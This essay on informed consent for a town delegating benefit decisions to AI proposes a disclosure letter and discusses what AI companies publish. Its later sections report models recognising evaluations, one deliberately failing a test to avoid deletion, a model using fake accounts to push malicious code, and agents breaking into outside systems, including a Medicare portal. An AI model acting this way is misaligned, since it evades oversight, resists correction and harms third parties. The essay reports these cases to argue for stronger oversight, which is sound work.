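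Where experts disagree, residents need the lowest and highest serious estimates, because a gamble that is good under one estimate may be bad under the other. They should also be told who paid for each estimate and whether it comes from counting cases or from somebody's judgement.

Residents need to know what the system may not do, because nobody can list everything that an open-ended permission allows. A list of exclusions can be short and exact, and residents can see from it which claims they keep.

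If no one can describe the endpoint, the best available substitute is to disclose who will decide the next step and on what evidence. A resident might accept "the council will vote after the auditor has published two years of error rates" but refuse "the office will extend the system when it thinks the time is right". Both procedures could have the same outcome, but only the first lets her see the evidence and lobby her councillor before the decision.

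She also needs to know which steps are hard to reverse and what it would take to leave. Otherwise she may agree to try a step, thinking she can go back, when going back would take the town two years.

Doctors have to discuss reasonable alternatives, and a town should do the same, including the option of not delegating. An office will naturally compare a new system with its current backlog, which makes almost any change look attractive. Four more caseworkers at $60,000 each would cost $240,000 a year, or $24 for each of the town's 10,000 adults. Residents who never hear that figure may think they have to choose between the AI system and a five-month wait.

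The letter should disclose the interests of whoever proposes the change, because they affect how far residents should rely on the rest of it. In 1990 California's Supreme Court held that a doctor must disclose research or financial interests that might affect his medical judgement. The patient, John Moore, had learned that his doctor was developing a valuable cell line from Moore's tissue. A supplier that earns a fee for each automated claim may sincerely believe its sales pitch, but residents should still know about the fee.

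Finally, all this information will go out of date, so the office must promise to report new findings, as American medical researchers already do.

### Are the proposer's expectations material?

It is harder to say whether the people who propose the first step must also tell residents where they think it will lead. In a Harvard lecture and an essay adapted from it, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), Dean Ball of OpenAI described what many people in the AI industry expect. The Harvard Crimson reports that he said insiders agree that AI will take over the direction of society "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they think it is good. They expect AI to become better than people at running companies and governments.

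Suppose the firm that sells the town its system shares this intuition and expects the town to reach the fifth step within ten years. The resident's letter covers only the first step, in which a caseworker reads every draft. The firm's expectation is surely material under the courts' reasonable-person test. She might welcome a tool that helps caseworkers but refuse it if she knew its maker saw it as the first step toward replacing them. Or she might accept it only if the council promised to keep them. Similarly, a surgeon who expects to amputate a patient's leg within a few years would have to tell her so before a small operation on her toe.

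Nobody can know where the delegation will end, but the supplier knows what it expects and must disclose that for the consent to be valid. Its expectation can also influence the outcome, because a supplier that expects caseworkers to disappear may not build the tools they would need to take the work back.

The obvious objection is that such forecasts are speculative. Doctors do not share every hunch, and a letter full of guesses about the 2030s could frighten people away from a useful service. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* describes speculative writing about artificial general intelligence as "more liable to confuse smart people and lead them astray" than to guide public action usefully. Ball himself thinks that adherents of the silent consensus have a poor record. He says that if someone had described today's AI to them five or ten years ago, they would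 probably have predicted far more joblessness than there is. His account of what insiders believe is also his own impression, not a survey. But he admits that he may be the one who is wrong. He told his Harvard audience that if autonomous AI companies start to beat human competitors, people may well have to abandon many of liberalism's basic principles.

The reply is a good reason not to present a forecast as a fact, but it does not make the forecast immaterial. A workable rule would require proposers to disclose the expectations they act on. If a manager remarks over lunch that AI will probably run everything one day, he need not put this in a letter. But if the supplier has priced its contract on the assumption that the fifth step will come, or the office has stopped training caseworkers because it expects not to need them, residents should hear about it.

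Some expectations at the AI companies are clearly material by this rule. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who believes no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". OpenAI paused parts of its frontier-model development after its agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A town about to depend on such models would want to know that their developers are worried enough to pause some of the work.

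Insiders publish their expectations, but often only as individuals. Ball's essay carries a note that the views are his own. In *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026), the first post on the OpenAI blog where the essay appeared, he wrote that posts there would generally convey their authors' views, not the company's positions. Employees' freedom to speak is useful, but a buyer who reads the blog still does not know what OpenAI is planning for. Companies may also have reasons to say less. *The AI Apocalypse Is Already Here* (Conti, 2026) mentions observers who blame Americans' dislike of AI on industry leaders' poor public relations. A company that believed this might stop talking about its forecasts while still acting on them.

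The wording of a forecast can also pressure people. If a supplier tells a resident that the fifth step will come whatever she chooses, refusing will seem pointless to her. A fair letter would say that the supplier expects the fifth step and that the council can prevent it.

### A letter for the third step

Suppose the town has hired an outside auditor, kept twelve caseworkers, and promised to go on paying claimants until a person has reviewed any refusal. It now wants the system to decide all claims. The middle column below shows what the town could write to residents, using invented figures.

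| Subject | What the office writes | What it still cannot say |
|---|---|---|
| What the system does | "The system decides routine claims. From March it will decide every claim, and staff will hear appeals. It made mistakes in 10 of the 500 routine claims we checked, and in 12 of 150 past disability claims." | The true error rate for disability claims, which could be anywhere from about 4 to 14 in 100 |
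| What is unknown | "We do not know how well it judges conditions that come and go. Testing 300 more files would tell us more and take four months. Nobody can yet know how well our staff will decide claims by hand after five years of hearing only appeals." | Any harm that nobody has thought of |
| Expert estimates | "We asked five outside experts how likely this change is to leave claimants worse off. Their answers ran from 1% to 30%. These are judgements, not counts." | Which expert is right |
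| What is excluded | "The system may not change who is eligible, read medical records you have not sent us, or stop a payment before a person has reviewed the refusal." | Which other uses residents would forbid if they thought of them |
| The next step | "The council will decide whether the system may write eligibility rules. It will ask you first, and will vote only after the auditor has published two years of error rates." | What those rules would be |
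| Going back | "Our twelve caseworkers could take the work back within six weeks. They cost $720,000 a year. If the town lets them go, rebuilding the service would take about two years." | Whether a later council will keep paying them |
| Alternatives | "You may ask for a caseworker, but you would wait about five months. The town could also keep the present arrangement, or hire four more caseworkers for $240,000 a year." | How much better the system would be if the town waited |
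| Interests | "The supplier earns $4 for each claim the system decides, and our office has to cut its budget. The supplier's ten-year plan assumes that the system will one day choose its own successor. The town has not agreed to this." | What the supplier expects but has not written down |
| New findings | "The auditor will publish error rates every three months. If mistakes on disability claims pass 10 in 100, we will give those claims back to caseworkers within a week and write to you." | How many mistakes claimants will never notice |

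The office could narrow some of these gaps if it waited. If it handles 200 disability claims a year, an error rate of 4 to 14 in 100 means 8 to 28 mistakes a year. The top of that range, 14 in 100, is above the rate at which the office promises to stop. If it tested the other 300 files and still found mistakes in 8 out of 100, the range would narrow to about 6 to 11 in 100. A resident could reasonably wait for that test before deciding whether to consent.

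Waiting will not fill the other gaps, and the office can only make promises about them. The resident cannot know what rules the system would write, but the council has promised to ask her first. Her consent to the third step therefore depends partly on whether the town keeps its promises, so the letter should disclose any earlier ones it has broken.

At the fifth step, the office could not describe the system that would decide claims, give its error rate, or offer a way to reverse the delegation, so it would have to leave those parts of the letter blank. An honest official who saw the blanks would not claim that residents had given informed consent to that step.

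### What AI companies publish

AI companies already publish a good deal about their models, mainly in long documents called system cards, which describe what a model can do, how it behaved in tests, and what worries the company. This is part of what a buyer needs to know, but system cards don't cover delegation paths. For example, town officials could read a whole system card without learning what it would take to stop using the model in their benefits office.

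Even the test results are hard to interpret, because models increasingly recognise tests. Apollo Research (2026) notes that a model that can deceive people and can detect tests may appear harmless until it is deployed. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a model that worked out the right answers to a test, then deliberately failed it to avoid deletion. It also reports British government tests in which Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time. The model mentioned this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11% for its predecessor, so testers could not tell whether it had recognised a test just by reading what it wrote.

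Suppose a model takes 100 tests, recognises 80 of them as tests, and misbehaves in one. If recognising a test doesn't change how it behaves, its real rate of misbehaviour is about 1%. But if it always behaves well when it recognises a test, the failure came from the other 20, and its rate when it thinks it isn't being tested is 5%. If it recognised 99 of the tests, the same failure would be compatible with misbehaving every time it thinks it isn't being tested.

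Anthropic measures a model's awareness of being tested more closely than someone reading transcripts could. For Claude Mythos 5.2, it used tools that read the model's internal states and a judge that scored each transcript from its behavioural audit. Awareness of being in a test seemed to shape a real choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changes the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, a buyer who knows the results are distorted cannot correct for the distortion.

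The direction is uncertain because a model may also behave worse if it thinks its surroundings are unreal. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026). *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the institute's researchers recreated the situation in simulations, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model seems to believe it is in a simulation. That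 seems right, because otherwise a model could excuse almost anything it did in a test by saying it thought the situation was simulated.

Newer models have behaved better, but according to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this is because training has improved or because the models detect that people are testing them. A buyer should hear about that disagreement, since only improved training would give much reason to expect better behaviour in use.

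The benefits office has the advantage that it can check a random sample of the system's real decisions afterwards, so there is no separate test for the system to recognise. Checking afterwards is useless for a rare catastrophe, though, because the first failure may be the catastrophe.

Outside testers can see only what companies show them. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released the model in September 2026 without submitting it to the institute, the first time the company had done so. A resident who is told that an independent body tests these models should also be told whether it tested this one.

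Companies may also not know what their models have done. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests accidentally connected to the internet. The company found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed them in July. It missed the fourth, from January, until August, when it was gathering transcripts to share with METR, an outside evaluator. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic deserves some credit for looking again and publishing the result. But the episode suggests that a promise to report new findings does little without a duty to search for them, and that preparing records for an outsider can expose gaps in a company's search.

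Even good information may never reach the people a system affects. Some tuberculosis programmes use software to read chest X-rays where specialists are scarce. In an early Tanzanian study, the software gave a higher score to a patient with tuberculosis than to one without it about 84% of the time. Someone whose disease it misses may go home untreated and infect others. Yet *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) reports that patients in such programmes are not told that AI has read their X-ray or how often it is wrong, and have no formal way to ask for a human check. Brown and Yamoah infer this mainly from how the programmes work, and they note that nobody has systematically studied what patients there understand. Their proposals include telling patients about the AI and guaranteeing a way to reach a human, which would be sensible even if some clinics already do so.

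### The Medicare breach

An incident in Australia shows how slowly a new finding can reach the people who need it. Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or other personal information. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and messages that the government tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened next.

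OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. On 10 September it emailed the agency that runs Medicare, using an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and nobody at the agency noticed the email until the next afternoon. The Prime Minister's office heard of the breach 92 days after it happened. Up to 54 of those days passed before OpenAI had recorded the incident, another 29 before the company told the agency, and the last nine inside the government.

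The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to give notice and called the way it did so unacceptable (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). OpenAI replied that it had notified the organisations concerned and was helping them investigate. The delay seems to have done little harm. But if an agent had instead altered benefit records, claimants might have gone twelve weeks without money before anyone knew why.

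A duty to report therefore needs a deadline and a named person to receive the report. The Australian public had never agreed to use this agent, so an agreement between OpenAI and its customers could not have protected them. Only a duty to anyone harmed, customer or not, would cover cases like this.

### Who reads the letter, and who explains it

Most residents will probably not read nine paragraphs about benefit administration. Spector-Bagdady and London observe that hospital forms have become so long and complex that patients rarely read or understand them. Hospitals also often present these forms when patients arrive, as take-it-or-leave-it terms, so patients agree unwittingly and under pressure. A stricter disclosure standard could make this worse.

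The office could put what most affects people on one page: the error rate, the right to a caseworker, the payments during review, and the supplier's plan for the fifth step. It could publish the rest for anyone who wants it. A disclosure can also protect people who never read it. If one in fifty of the town's 600 claimants reads the whole document, one of those twelve readers may notice that the disability figures are based on only 150 files and complain to the auditor. The 588 who didn't read it would benefit from her complaint but would be no better informed, so the town should not say they gave informed consent.

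AI could explain the letter to people who find it difficult. Allen, Levy and Wilkinson (2025), in *Empowering Patient Autonomy*, argue that this need not make a decision less a person's own, because people already rely on friends, maps and calculators to make decisions. They think language models could help patients understand medical information, work out what they value, and decide in ways that suit their culture. They also worry about who is responsible for what patients come to believe, and whether the resulting choice is authentic. The worry is greatest when a model helps people work out what they value. A claimant who is unsure whether she cares about having a human caseworker might be easy to persuade that she doesn't, and persuading her would save the supplier money.

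*Is Consent-GPT valid?* (2025) tested how the public sees such explanations. The researchers gave 376 British adults a story about Robin, who needs an operation to remove a gallbladder. Everyone read the same conversation about its risks and alternatives, but some believed that Robin was talking to the surgeon, some to a junior doctor, and some to an AI app called Consent-GPT. Participants generally judged the consent valid when the app did the explaining, but rated it lower than consent that a human doctor had sought. They did so even though Robin could use the app for two weeks, whereas the doctors had only ten minutes on the morning of the operation. (This is not unrealistic. In an earlier survey of 550 British surgeons, 49% said they finished such discussions in ten minutes or less.)

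When Robin suffered a complication that nobody had mentioned beforehand, participants were much more willing to support suing the hospital, regardless of who had given the explanation. People do not seem more forgiving of an omission when an AI gives the explanation.

Because every participant read the same text, the experiment measured attitudes to AI, not whether patients understand more when they talk to it or how often it misinforms them. The surgeon also reviewed and approved the paperwork in all three versions. The results therefore support using AI for explanations that a responsible person can check.

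The benefits office can meet that condition at the third step, because an auditor can compare the system's answers with the letter. The condition may fail for a superintelligence's plans. If no human understood a plan, nobody could tell whether the explanation matched it. Voters could judge the explanation only by how convincing it was, and a sufficiently persuasive system could make a bad plan convincing.

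### Disclosure as an excuse

A frank letter could also help the office more than the residents. The office could answer every later complaint by pointing to the letter's warnings, much as defendants have done under the law on assumption of risk. If that worked, the office could gain legal protection by writing longer lists of unknowns instead of testing the system.

Spector-Bagdady and London think some decisions should not depend on an individual's agreement. A hospital does not ask each patient how to sterilise its operating rooms, because every patient needs them to be safe. Similarly, a benefits system should meet a minimum standard of accuracy before the office asks anyone to accept it, and the auditor should be able to stop the office from asking.

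The letter can close much of the remaining loophole by stating that agreeing does not reduce anyone's right to compensation, and that the office remains responsible for mistakes it could have prevented. If an office refused to include this statement, it would show residents that it wanted their signatures to limit its own liability.

### Loyalty and independent oversight

No letter can list every situation, so the people who hold power over residents also need duties that apply to the unlisted ones. A duty of loyalty requires someone who manages another person's affairs to act in that person's interest, not her own. The law already imposes such duties on trustees and lawyers. The legal scholar Jack Balkin has argued that companies holding people's data should owe them something similar. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected that the directors of such companies already owe loyalty to their shareholders,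 who often profit when users lose out.

That objection also applies to the town's supplier, which earns more when the system decides more claims. The town could put a duty of loyalty in the contract, but it should also remove the temptation, perhaps by paying a fixed yearly fee instead of $4 a claim. The office has its own conflict, since it is supposed to both help claimants and save money. It could at least forbid the system to treat refusals as savings.

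A supplier's loyalty to residents can make up for some of what they don't know. If the supplier discovered that claimants with poor English were missing out on money, a disclosure rule might require only a line in the next quarterly report. A loyal supplier would fix the problem and tell those claimants at once, even if nobody had foreseen it. Steinberg's view that institutions can make consent valid despite radical ignorance is most convincing where people have this kind of protection.

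But being loyal to someone does not give a system permission to act for them. A devoted nephew who empties his aunt's bank account to invest it for her has no right to do so, even if he doubles her money. Loyalty also doesn't help much when residents' interests conflict. If a new rule would move money from single adults to families with children, somebody with authority would still have to choose, even if the system were loyal to all of them. And for a very capable AI, acting loyally would amount to being aligned. Nobody can yet verify that from test results that the model's awareness of being tested may have distorted.

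Independent oversight can replace another part of what consent normally requires. Residents do not have to assess the error rates if a competent auditor does it for them, just as patients do not inspect the sterilising equipment. The auditor needs a legal right to see the system and its records, because an auditor who depends on invitations may not be invited to examine the next version. She also needs a budget that the office cannot cut and the power to stop a step in the delegation.

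Even then, she can tell residents only how likely a mistake is, not whether they should accept that risk. After reading the same audit, one claimant may choose a decision in ten minutes and another may choose to wait five months for a caseworker. If the office thinks the second claimant is choosing badly, it may tell her why, but it still has to give her file to a caseworker.
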